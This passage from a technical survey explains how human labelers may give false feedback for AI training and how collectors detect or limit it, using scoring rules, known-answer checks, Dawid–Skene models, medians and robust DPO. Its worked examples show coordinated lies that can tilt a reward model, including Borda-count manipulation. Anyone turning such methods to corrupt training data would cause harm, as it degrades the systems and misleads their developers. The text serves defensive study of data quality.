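| Two fifths of the others invert | $0.83 | $25.00 |
| Everyone else is honest, but there is only an even chance of payment | $0.33 | $10.00 |
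| Two fifths invert, and there is only an even chance of payment | $1.67 | $50.00 |
| Half or more of the others invert | No stake is enough | No stake is enough |

These are beliefs, so a rumour that many labelers are lying can raise the price of honesty even if it is false.

Labelers also have to believe that honesty pays, which they can't easily check. Miller and colleagues note that honest raters will sometimes lose money by chance and may blame their honesty, and that few people will be able to verify the mathematics, so they suggest relying on outside experts or auditors. If labelers distrust the developer, an independent custodian could also hold the money and calculate the payments.

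Protecting answers with random noise makes payment more expensive. If each labeler's device reverses a quarter of their choices, two honest labelers' reports match on 57.5% of shared items instead of 80%. The expected payment falls from 0.3 to 0.075 of the stake, so the support worker's $5 has to rise to $20 to compensate.

Ordinary chatbot users may receive no payment that the developer could adjust. Cai and Li (2025) observe in *Users as Annotators* that users who choose between two replies have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently.

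### When a grievance coordinates the answers

A shared fear can lead labelers to give the same false answers without any agreement between them. Suppose they compare answers about a government, and all of them can tell which answer is politically safe. If they all choose it, they match on every shared comparison. The safe answer appears first in half of the pairs, so their choices of "first" or "second" match on only half of the unrelated comparisons. Each labeler then earns 0.5 of the stake, compared with 0.3 for answering honestly.

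If one labeler answers honestly and prefers the safe answer 60% of the time, they earn only 0.1. Raising the stake makes this worse, because the collector is paying people to give in to their fear. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof that honesty pays best doesn't cover this case, since labelers in their model notice only each item's quality.

Choosing pairs of labelers at random and keeping their identities secret makes private deals harder, but it doesn't stop labelers from coordinating on a cue they can all see. Adding labelers whom the collector trusts to be honest helps more against laziness than against a shared grievance. If a tenth of labelers are reliably honest and the rest give one answer to everything, a labeler who switches to honest answers earns 0.03 of the stake instead of nothing. But if the other nine tenths are inverting their answers, a labeler who switches to honest ones goes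 from an expected gain of 0.24 to an expected loss of 0.24. Honest answers earn more than inverted ones only when honest labelers outnumber inverters.

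## Looking for misreporting in the answers already collected

Once people have answered, a collector can't change what it promised or paid them, but it can still check the data. It can't identify a consistent liar from the answers alone, so every check needs something to compare them with, such as a correct answer the collector already knows, the same person's answer on another day, or an estimate of the truth based on what others said.

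### Questions with known answers

Collectors often mix questions with known answers into ordinary work, such as a comparison between a correct sum and a wrong one.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) finds that a good check question for preference data has a nearly certain answer and looks like any other question. If honest people choose the expected output 95% of the time, three questions are enough to tell an honest labeler from one who always reverses their real preference, with less than a 1% risk of error. If honest people choose it only 60% of the time, the collector needs about 130 questions. The question should look ordinary because a labeler who recognises a check can answer it honestly and lie elsewhere. In experiments on Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed labelers' behaviour better than items that tell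 people which answer to select.

People can also pass checks without doing the task. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes 15 workers who passed three versions of the known-answer questions but failed a fourth, in which the researchers had manipulated the file sizes. The workers had apparently been judging the videos by file size. With the original checks, accepted raters scored lightly compressed video an average of 1.9 points below the original. With better checks, which rejected 38.8% of submissions, the difference was 0.1 points. Labelers comparing chatbot answers could take a similar shortcut if the longer answer were correct in every check.

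Known-answer questions can reveal carelessness and wholesale inversion. They miss a labeler who lies only about politics, unless some of the checks concern politics.

### Repeated and reworded questions

When questions have no shared right answer, a collector can compare each person's answers with their other answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this can suit preference comparisons better than having an expert review a labeler's choices.

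Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer A. A careful labeler and a careful expert would agree only 58% of the time, because their tastes differ, while someone choosing at random would agree with the expert 50% of the time. The collector would need the expert to review more than 400 comparisons to tell the careful labeler from the random one with a 5% risk of error either way. If the careful labeler makes the same choice 90% of the time when shown a comparison again, 13 repeated comparisons are enough.

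Collectors can also base pay on these checks. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of checks grows, pay that rises steadily with a labeler's score approaches the ideal result faster than a single bonus for passing. With four times as many checks, the shortfall drops to a quarter under the rising pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus. The proof covers labelers who want to save effort, not those who want to do damage.

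Asking the same question twice doesn't catch someone with firm preferences who reverses every answer, because their answers stay consistent. Someone with firm preferences who reverses a random fifth of their answers repeats only 68% of their choices, but so does an honest person who chooses option A over option B 80% of the time.

Rewording a question can test a specific suspicion. A collector could show labelers the same criticism of a government twice, once naming their own country and once naming another. If labelers reject the criticism only when it names their own country, they may be afraid, or they may sincerely think better of their own government.

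### What inconsistency reveals

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. About 20% of the nearly identical pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were rated that far apart. Both figures are uncertain. An additional check using many more PRISM pairs gave about 55%, and four of the seven PluriHarms pairs differed in ways that could justify different ratings. For instance, one pair consisted of a request about pupils' grades and another about their personal details. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent,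 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

To study filtering, they used another measure. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings.

On average, the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half. The paper also describes this gap as the shift that filtering produces, but removing either half moves the average by only half the gap, or 6.6 points.

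The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, who decided by majority vote whether each request was harmful. Panels of consistent raters disagreed with panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters disagreed with them on 11. The paper's figure of 18.6% for verdicts flipped by filtering seems to combine the two counts, but removing only the inconsistent raters flipped about 11%.

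The measure can also penalise careful people. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe requests, so someone who gives every privacy request a score of 80 looks more consistent than someone who distinguishes between them.

Inconsistency is a poor sign of lying. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same reply. They attributed 25 to the person having no real preference, as with a routine greeting, 14 to the person weighing real considerations differently each time, four to confusion or inattention, and one to genuine but unsettled views. Lying was not one of their categories, so it can't be ruled out, but the cases can be explained without it. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of the similar pairs they rated, so a collector that treated inconsistency as dishonesty would suspect ordinary raters.

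### Response times, behaviour and anonymity

Response times are mainly useful for finding people who don't read the outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast work. If two outputs take a minute to read, someone who chooses after five seconds hasn't compared them properly, whatever their motive. Slow answers are harder to interpret. A liar may need extra time to reverse a judgment, but difficult comparisons also take longer, and honest people may think harder about sensitive subjects.

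Comparing people's answers with their behaviour can help reveal misreporting, because settled preferences tend to predict what people do. Suppose a customer-support worker rates an AI's replies as poor but regularly sends them to customers unchanged. She may be misreporting, or she may be short of time. People can also want an AI to meet a higher standard than they apply themselves. And those who know that the AI learns from their behaviour may change how they behave as well as what they say, as the music listeners did.

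A collector that has changed whether it promises anonymity can compare answers from before and after the change. Suppose the same labelers worked under their own names until June and anonymously afterwards. The share choosing the cautious answer to political questions falls from 62% to 54%, while the share choosing the longer of two recipes falls from 70% to 69%. The extra fall of 7 points on political questions suggests that fear shaped some of the earlier answers, unless political events changed people's minds. Randomly assigning the promise of anonymity would rule out that explanation.

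The collector should also check whether anonymous labelers get known-answer questions wrong more often than identified labelers do. If so, anonymity may have encouraged carelessness or sabotage as well as honesty.

### Estimating each labeler's errors

The *Dawid–Skene model*, published in 1979, uses many people's answers to estimate the true labels and each labeler's error pattern together. Each labeler has a table of probabilities, such as how often they report B when A is really better. Starting from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, the method repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

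1. Use the error tables to calculate how likely each answer is to be the true one.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate each labeler's error table.

If A and B are equally likely to begin with, each labeler multiplies the odds that A is better by

P(their answer if A is better) ÷ P(their answer if B is better).

A vote for A from a labeler who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds that A is correct by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A vote for B from a labeler who is wrong 80% of the time also multiplies those odds by 4, so the second labeler is as informative as the first, provided their error pattern is constant.

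Suppose two labelers who are each right 80% of the time disagree, one choosing A and the other B. A third, who is wrong 80% of the time, chooses B. The first two votes cancel out, and the third makes A four times as likely as B. The model therefore gives A an 80% probability, although two of the three labelers chose B.

The method has to start by assuming that most labelers are honest, or it could get every label backwards. It also assumes that labelers make their errors independently. If most of them give the same safe answer to sensitive questions, the method will treat that answer as correct and mark the honest labelers as unreliable.

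*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to preference data, with ties as a third possible answer. The method first estimates which output is better in each comparison and how reliable each labeler is. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable labelers agree.

They tested it on two datasets, including MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. The table shows how often a small language model trained on MultiPref with DPO beat older versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks.

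| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the comparisons labelers were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Estimated labels, but no extra weight for agreement | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the estimated labels. The method classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. It left ties out of training, so some of the gain may come from discarding contested comparisons. Results varied with the model and training method. One length-adjusted win rate rose from 73.1% to 80.1%, while one Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

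Huang and colleagues did not test the method on deliberate liars. Most labelers with reliability scores below 0.4 had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a low score is not evidence of sabotage.

The weighting step also misuses the model's reliability estimates for inverters. Suppose two labelers with reliability 0.8 choose A and an inverter with reliability 0.2 chooses B. The inverter's vote is evidence for A, but this step counts it as a weak vote for B, which lowers measured agreement from 1 to about 0.5 on the method's scale from 0 to 1.

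### A lie confined to one subject

A labeler who lies about only one subject doesn't have a constant error pattern. Suppose someone is normally right 80% of the time but inverts their answers on one political subject, which makes up 5% of the items. Their overall accuracy is

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%.

An 80% accuracy rate measured on 200 items has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a 3-point drop could easily be due to chance. The collector would need more than 1,100 items to have a good chance of detecting a drop that small.

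The lie is easy to detect if the collector scores the items on the subject separately. Ten of the 200 items concern it, and an honest labeler should get about eight of them right, compared with about two for a labeler who inverts their answers. Flagging anyone who gets four or fewer right catches 97% of such liars and wrongly flags 0.6% of honest labelers.

Even at that small error rate, testing 200 honest labelers on 20 subjects each would produce about 25 false alarms. A collector should therefore choose the subjects in advance, or use new items to retest the people it flags.

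An ordinary Dawid–Skene model would make the effect of this lie worse. It gives the labeler a single accuracy of 77%, so each inverted answer multiplies the odds by about 3.3 in favour of the wrong output, when it should multiply them by 4 in favour of the right one. A separate error table for each subject would fix this, but a table estimated from only ten answers would be imprecise.

The collector also needs to know the right answers on the sensitive subject. It could ask which of two answers about politics gives the correct date, but someone who lies only about opinions would pass that test. For opinions, a list experiment could estimate what the group privately thinks, but it couldn't identify who lied.

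### Judging users nobody can supervise

A developer can't easily add checks to ordinary chatbot use, because users write their own questions and have no duty to answer twice. Cai and Li propose showing them one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, while people who click at random will choose each equally often. Their model is

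P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + *η*(*μ* − 1/2),

where *μ* is how often attentive people prefer the stronger model and *η* is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If *μ* is 74%, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times.

The method estimates *η* from each user's history and keeps or drops all of that user's comparisons. It doesn't need names, but the developer has to know which answers came from the same person.

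Cai and Li tested filtering users by attentiveness on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to simulate attentive judgment. In one test, keeping the most attentive 80% raised the trained model's win rate against the version it started from, from 58% to 64%. Filtering didn't help when the two models were equally good, because attentive and careless users made the same pattern of choices.

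The statistical model can't represent deliberate inversion, since *η* can't be negative. A user who inverted every answer would choose the stronger model about 13 times in 50, and the method would probably drop them as careless, but it would keep a user who inverted only political comparisons.

The method can also misclassify unusual taste as carelessness. Cai and Li point out that *μ* = 0.6 with full attention and *μ* = 1 with *η* = 0.2 both predict that a user will choose the stronger model 60% of the time. The method could therefore discount answers from someone who reads carefully but often prefers the weaker model's shorter replies.

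### When filters remove honest minorities

Any filter that rewards agreement may remove people who honestly disagree. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of scoring labelers on two datasets. Earlier quality checks had identified the people in each dataset who gave low-quality answers, called spammers. One dataset contained safety ratings by 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers.

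The filters often removed dissenters instead of spammers. Once they had removed more than about 5% of people, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine respondents. On the workers' survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming nobody was a spammer.

Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with others more often than a thoughtful dissenter. So a frightened labeler who always chooses the politically safe answer could look more reliable than a colleague who answers honestly.

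Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing very few people on the basis of their answers. A collector can also rely more on factual known-answer questions, which don't penalise unusual opinions.

Another reply is to stop assuming that everyone shares one true answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate true label for each group of labelers, along with each person's reliability. In a simulation, 150 labelers, a fifth of them in a minority group, judged 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid–Skene and similar models recovered fewer of the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority because some items had too few minority labelers.

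NUTMEG requires knowing which group each labeler belongs to. Asking labelers about their politics or nationality could make distrustful people more guarded, although a collector might be able to infer their groups from their answers instead. Groups also don't capture all honest disagreement. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings and more educated people gave lower ones, but these traits explained only a small part of the variation in the ratings.

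*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) presents a model for weighting raters in Community Notes, a system in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. The model first accounts for the match between a rater's ideology and a note's, so a conservative shouldn't lose influence for disliking a progressive note on ideological grounds. It then gives more influence to raters whose remaining judgments track how helpful people across the political spectrum find a note. Stronger ideological leanings correlated only weakly with lower rater quality scores. This approach suits judgments with some shared standard, such as helpfulness, better than pure matters of taste.

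These replies protect honest minorities, but they can also protect groups that lie together. If a fifth of labelers coordinate to invert political comparisons, NUTMEG could treat their answers as the group's sincere view. To test for this, the collector could offer a random half of the group stronger anonymity. People who lied out of fear might then change their answers, while honest dissenters would have no reason to. Committed saboteurs might not change theirs either, so the collector would also need to check whether the group fails factual questions on the same subject.

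## Combining answers so that lying gains little

A collector that can't tell which answers are false can still limit what they achieve. Payment schemes make honesty profitable, but the collector can also combine answers using a *strategyproof* rule, under which nobody can get a result they prefer by lying about what they want, whatever others do.

### Why a median is hard to game

Suppose five people rate an AI's answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 out of 10, and each wants the combined rating to be as close as possible to their own. The table shows what the person who thinks 3 can achieve.

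| Their report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 5.4 | 5 |
| 0 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 9 | 6.6 | 6 |

Reporting 0 pulls the mean towards 3 but doesn't change the median, the middle rating. Someone below the median can move it only by reporting a number above it, which moves the result further from the one they want. The reverse is true for people above the median, and the person in the middle already has the result they want.

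The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that this works whenever preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite point on a line and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. Even a group that coordinates its reports can't improve the result for all its members.

Moulin also showed that a collector can add fixed ratings of its own before taking the median. Adding four zeros to the five ratings above makes the median 3, the lowest rating anyone gave. Adding three zeros and a ten makes it 4, the second-lowest. A collector that wants to be cautious about harmful outputs could therefore use a low rating instead of the middle one without giving anyone a reason to lie.

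### Why no rule works for every question

The options in many choices can't be ordered along a line. Suppose 100 labelers vote for a chatbot's style, and the style with the most votes wins. Forty prefer detailed answers, 35 prefer brief ones and 25 prefer bullet points. If everyone votes honestly, detailed answers win. But if the 25 who prefer bullet points like detailed answers least, six of them can vote for brief answers instead, and brief answers will win 41 to 40.

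A cleverer voting rule can't remove this problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, which always picks the same person's favourite. Strategyproof rules that use chance can do little more than choose the dictator at random or restrict the result to two fixed options.

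The theorem does not apply to the median because single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings, such as liking 3 and 9 but hating 5. It also does not apply to a majority vote between two outputs, because there is no third option. A labeler who wants the better of two outputs to win should therefore vote honestly if the vote settles only that choice. In RLHF, however, each vote also affects how the reward model scores other outputs.

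### Strategic labelers in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues model this problem by giving each output a list of features, such as brevity and warmth. Each labeler weights these features differently, and an output's value to a labeler is the weighted sum of its features. Labelers compare a fixed set of pairs of outputs. Honest labelers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their true weights, while strategic ones choose as if they had different weights.

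A training method is strategyproof in this model if no labeler can get a final system they value more, on average, by inventing weights than by answering honestly. This must hold whatever the other labelers answer.

Suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Output A scores 1/2 on each feature. Output B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The developer estimates both people's weights and picks the output with the higher total value.

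| Weights Ana's answers imply | Total for A | Total for B | Winner | Ana's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | 1 | 3/4 | A | 1/2 |
| (1, −1) | 1/2 | 3/4 | B | 3/4 |

Ana can tell this lie by choosing the colder of two equally brief answers more than half the time. She gains 1/4, while Ben's value falls from 1/2 to 0. A similar example shows that lying can also work against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to do the best for whoever is worst off. If Ben values both features equally, pretending to dislike warmth makes Ana look like the person who most needs B.

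Making a method strategyproof can worsen the system it trains. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best possible system. Their proof gives every output its own feature, so that labelers can rank outputs in any order. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that few such rules exist.

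For example, suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite output, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a dictator picks their favourite, which is worth 1. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help. A rule limited to two fixed outputs can also fail, because both might be worthless to everyone. These are worst cases, and labelers who mostly agree would lose much less.

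### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues make further assumptions and propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeler's choices. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from their own comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
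3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers. Repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins, which gives a range of possible medians.
4. Value each way the system could behave by the least favourable medians in that range.
5. Train the system to behave in the way that has the highest of these cautious values.

An example with a third labeler, Cal, whose weights are (1/2, 1/2), shows how the median helps. The example ignores the margins of error. If everyone is honest, the average and median weights are both (1/2, 1/2), and A wins. Ana's lie lowers the average weight for warmth to 1/6, which is enough for B to win, but the median weight stays at 1/2, so A still wins when the median is used.

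This protection depends on being able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. Formally, the combinations of features that the system can produce must fill a box, so that it can be as brief as possible and as warm as possible at once. If the only choices are A and B, a different set of weights lets Ana beat the median:

| | Weight for brevity | Weight for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.4 |
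| Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Cal | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Median if Ana is honest | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Median if Ana claims −1 for warmth | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With honest answers, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.375. Ana's lie reduces A's score to 0.35, so B wins. B is worth 0.75 to her and A only 0.70, so she gains. If the developer could adjust the features separately, it would maximise both whether or not she lied, because both medians would remain positive. But real features often conflict. For example, a chatbot can't make an answer both as short and as thorough as possible.

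When the box assumption holds, the algorithm is approximately strategyproof. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a labeler's gain from lying is at most

constant × *κ* × √(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. The number *κ* is larger when a labeler's comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the system might end up behaving. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. The limit isn't zero because errors in the estimates can turn a slightly positive median into a negative one.

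The algorithm also limits how far the final system falls short of the best one. If *κ** measures how poorly labelers' comparisons cover the best system's behaviour, the shortfall is at most roughly

constant × √(*d*/*k*) + constant × *κ** × *k* × √(*d*/*n*).

Adding labelers reduces the left-hand term but increases the right-hand one. To double the number of labelers without increasing the right-hand term, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The method is therefore better suited to a small team whose members each judge thousands of outputs than to millions of chatbot users who each click a few times.

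The formula also relies on the median preference approaching the average as the number of labelers grows. That is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 70% of labelers give warmth a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 1. The median stays at −0.1 and the average at 0.23, however many labelers the developer hires. A median-based system would avoid warmth, although warmth would do more good than harm overall.

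### The vote hidden in ordinary RLHF

Most developers instead fit one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this model ranks outputs by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each output by the average share of people who choose it over each of the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any output any score.

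Voters have long known how to manipulate a Borda count. Suppose 55 of 100 labelers rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, A, C. B's supporters can lie by ranking C above A.

| Who lies | Borda count for A | Borda count for B | Borda count for C | Top-ranked output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 77.5% | 72.5% | 0% | A |
| 11 of B's supporters | 72% | 72.5% | 5.5% | B |
| All 45 of B's supporters | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% | B |

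Eleven liars are enough to change the result, even if they answer the question about A and B honestly. A developer who checked that comparison would find that 55% of people chose A, but the reward model would score B higher.

A minority may also have a sympathetic reason to give false feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour answers that leave the grant out, because comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. A low-income student who understood this could reject every answer that omitted the grant, even when the alternative was worse.

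*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists voting rules that are harder to manipulate, including rules that choose any output that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. In the example, A would win under such a rule even if all 45 lied. But the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem means people could still manipulate such a rule in other cases.

However, ordinary RLHF is strategyproof under some conditions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that faces the same mix of two-way choices in use as in training and chooses at random, picking higher-scoring outputs more often. The paper also assumes that values depend on fixed features, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, and that labelers always choose the output they prefer.

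In that setting, the lie about A and C makes the finished system pick C more often and A less often, while B's overall share of wins stays the same. B's supporters prefer A to C, so they lose by lying. But if the developer trains the system to favour whichever output scores highest, as RLHF usually does, the same lie helps B win. Labelers whose honest choices are inconsistent can also gain by exaggerating, choosing one side every time.

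Wojtowicz and colleagues also study a rule that answers each query as a randomly chosen labeler would. This rule is strategyproof because a labeler's answer matters only if they are chosen, and then it alone determines the output. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each labeler, because a single model that answers with the right amount of randomness can match the rule's average results or come arbitrarily close.

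In the worst case, this rule can lose nearly all the achievable benefit, for instance when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. The researchers calculated the loss from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, and it was limited in all four. They applied the rule to existing choices, so they didn't test whether people would answer honestly if they knew about the rule.

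### Giving accurate labelers more influence

If a developer eventually learns which answers were right, it can reward accuracy with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a method in which labelers report the probability that one output is better than another. The developer averages their reports, giving each labeler a weight. Once it learns which output was better, it updates the weights:

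new weight = old weight × (1 − *α* × average squared error),

where *α* controls how quickly weights change. The error is the difference between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the output turned out better and 0 if it didn't.

Squared error is another proper scoring rule, so people minimize their expected error by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they say so, 0.28 if they report 80% and 0.40 if they report 100%. Other formulas can reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a rule that sets the weight to 1 for an absolute error of up to 0.2, to 0.5 for an error above 0.2 and up to 0.5, and to 0 for anything larger. Someone who believes 60% expects a weight of 0.3 if they are honest, but 0.6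 if they report 80% or more.

Hao and Duan also show that workers can gain influence under the Dawid–Skene model by siding with the expected majority.

They prove that their own method does almost as well as always trusting the most accurate worker, even though nobody knows at the start who that is. With *N* workers and *T* rounds, its total squared error exceeds that worker's by at most 3√(*T* ln *N* / 2). For five workers, this limit averages about 0.12 per round over 500 rounds and 0.012 over 50,000.

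In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could ask only one worker per round, that worker's chance of being asked rose to nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were in use. Their method corrected more of the original model's mistakes than any of the five alternatives they tested, including the median. The reports came from a dataset of radio measurements, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to the rule.

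The method only works when somebody can check the outcome, which rules out matters of taste. Traffic sensors, for example, can later confirm whether a road was congested. Even if up to 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a worker's most profitable report is still within 5 percentage points of their real belief.

Hao and Duan also assume that workers want as much weight as possible for its own sake. A saboteur might instead build up weight by answering honestly and then use it to do damage. With the recommended *α* for five workers and 500 rounds, a completely false report reduces a worker's weight by only about 5%. Someone with 90% of the total weight could give false reports for about 40 rounds before losing their majority, even if everyone else was perfectly accurate.

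Whether a median works also depends on what people want. In Hao and Duan's 2024 model, labelers want the developer to select their own report, so under a median rule they all try to guess the middle. Moulin's proof doesn't apply to them because it assumes that people care about the result, not whose report produces it.

### When people misreport anyway

A strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee honest answers, because people may not realise that honesty is best. Graduating medical students in the United States rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and an algorithm assigns them places. Economists designed it so that applicants generally do best by ranking hospitals in their true order. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 students a similar task, with money at stake, just after they took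 part in the real match, and 23% misrepresented their preferences.

Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) defines a rule as *obviously strategyproof* if, whenever someone could start to lie, the worst result they could get by being honest is at least as good as the best they could get by lying. People can then see that honesty is safe without working out what everyone else might do.

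Li tested this with a game in which players received money prizes in a random order of priority. When players ranked the prizes in advance, 36% of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had been honest. When players took turns choosing from the prizes that were left, only 7% did. Honesty was the best strategy in both versions, but this was obvious only when players took turns.

The median is strategyproof, but it is not "obviously strategyproof". Someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 might truthfully report 3 and get a result of 9 if everyone else reports 9, or falsely report 0 and get a result of 3 if everyone else reports 3. To see that lying doesn't help, they have to compare the two reports while holding everyone else's fixed.

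The random-labeler rule can pass Li's test if the developer picks the labeler at random before they answer and tells them, "Your choice will decide this question." A labeler who lies could then only replace the output they want with the other one. The developer can pick and tell labelers this way more easily for a few important decisions than for the millions of choices a chatbot makes.

People who understand the rule may still not believe that the collector will follow it. Suppose the person who thinks 3 expects everyone else's rating to be higher, and suspects that the collector will secretly use the mean. Reporting 0 instead of 3 doesn't change the result if the collector uses the median, and brings it 0.6 points closer to 3 if the collector uses the mean. Even slight doubt therefore gives them a reason to lie. The false rating would distort the result if the collector later reused the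 ratings in another way.

An outside auditor could reduce such doubts by publishing all the ratings without names, so that people could check the median themselves. But some people might fear that someone would recognise their answers.

### When the motive is privacy or protest

Strategyproofness removes only the incentive to lie for a better result. Someone who fears reprisal cares about who sees their answer, and taking the median doesn't hide it. In a group of 1,000, one person's rating will rarely change the median noticeably, so even a small fear can outweigh the benefit of answering honestly. If more than half the group gives the same safe rating, that rating becomes the median.

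Protesters create the same problem here as under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Someone who wants the system to fail reports their preference honestly by choosing the worse output.

A median can still limit the damage one protester does. In the original example, if the person who thinks 9 reports 0, the mean falls by 1.8 points and the median by only 1. But a median isn't always more robust than a mean when many people lie together. The table shows what happens when a fifth of a large group reports 0 and everyone else is honest.

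| Honest ratings | Mean and median without the protest | Mean with the protest | Median with the protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 40 to 60 | 50 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 50 | 40 | 37.5 |

When honest people mostly agree, false ratings given in protest move the median little. When honest people disagree widely, few ratings fall near the middle, so the false ratings move the median further than the mean.

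Some distrustful people will refuse to take part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a platform's contracting process affects who becomes a labeler. If critics of a developer turn down its contracts, even a perfectly strategyproof rule will combine only the answers of the people who accepted.

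## Training on answers when some are false

People who fear reprisal or want the system to fail may answer falsely even under a strategyproof rule. A developer that has to train on their answers can allow for false ones by estimating how many there are or by limiting the damage they can do.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Warner's estimator works for any random reversal, whatever causes it. If each answer comes out reversed with the same probability *e*, whichever output the person prefers, then

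true share = (observed share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

With *e* = 0.2, an observed 68% becomes 0.48/0.6 = 80%.

A developer can correct the training loss in the same way. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, makes chosen outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely than they were before training. These changes stand in for the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model, so they imply a probability P(A) that people prefer A. As with a reward model, the loss is L(A) = −ln P(A) when the label favours A, and L(B) = −ln P(B) when it favours B. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace L(A) with

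corrected loss for a label favouring A = ((1 − *e*) L(A) − *e* L(B)) / (1 − 2*e*),

and swap A and B when the label favours B.

If a comparison's true label is A, the developer sees A with probability 1 − *e* and B with probability *e*. Averaging the two corrected losses with those weights cancels the L(B) terms and leaves ((1 − *e*)² − *e*²) L(A) / (1 − 2*e*), which equals L(A). So on average, the developer trains on the loss it would have had with true labels.

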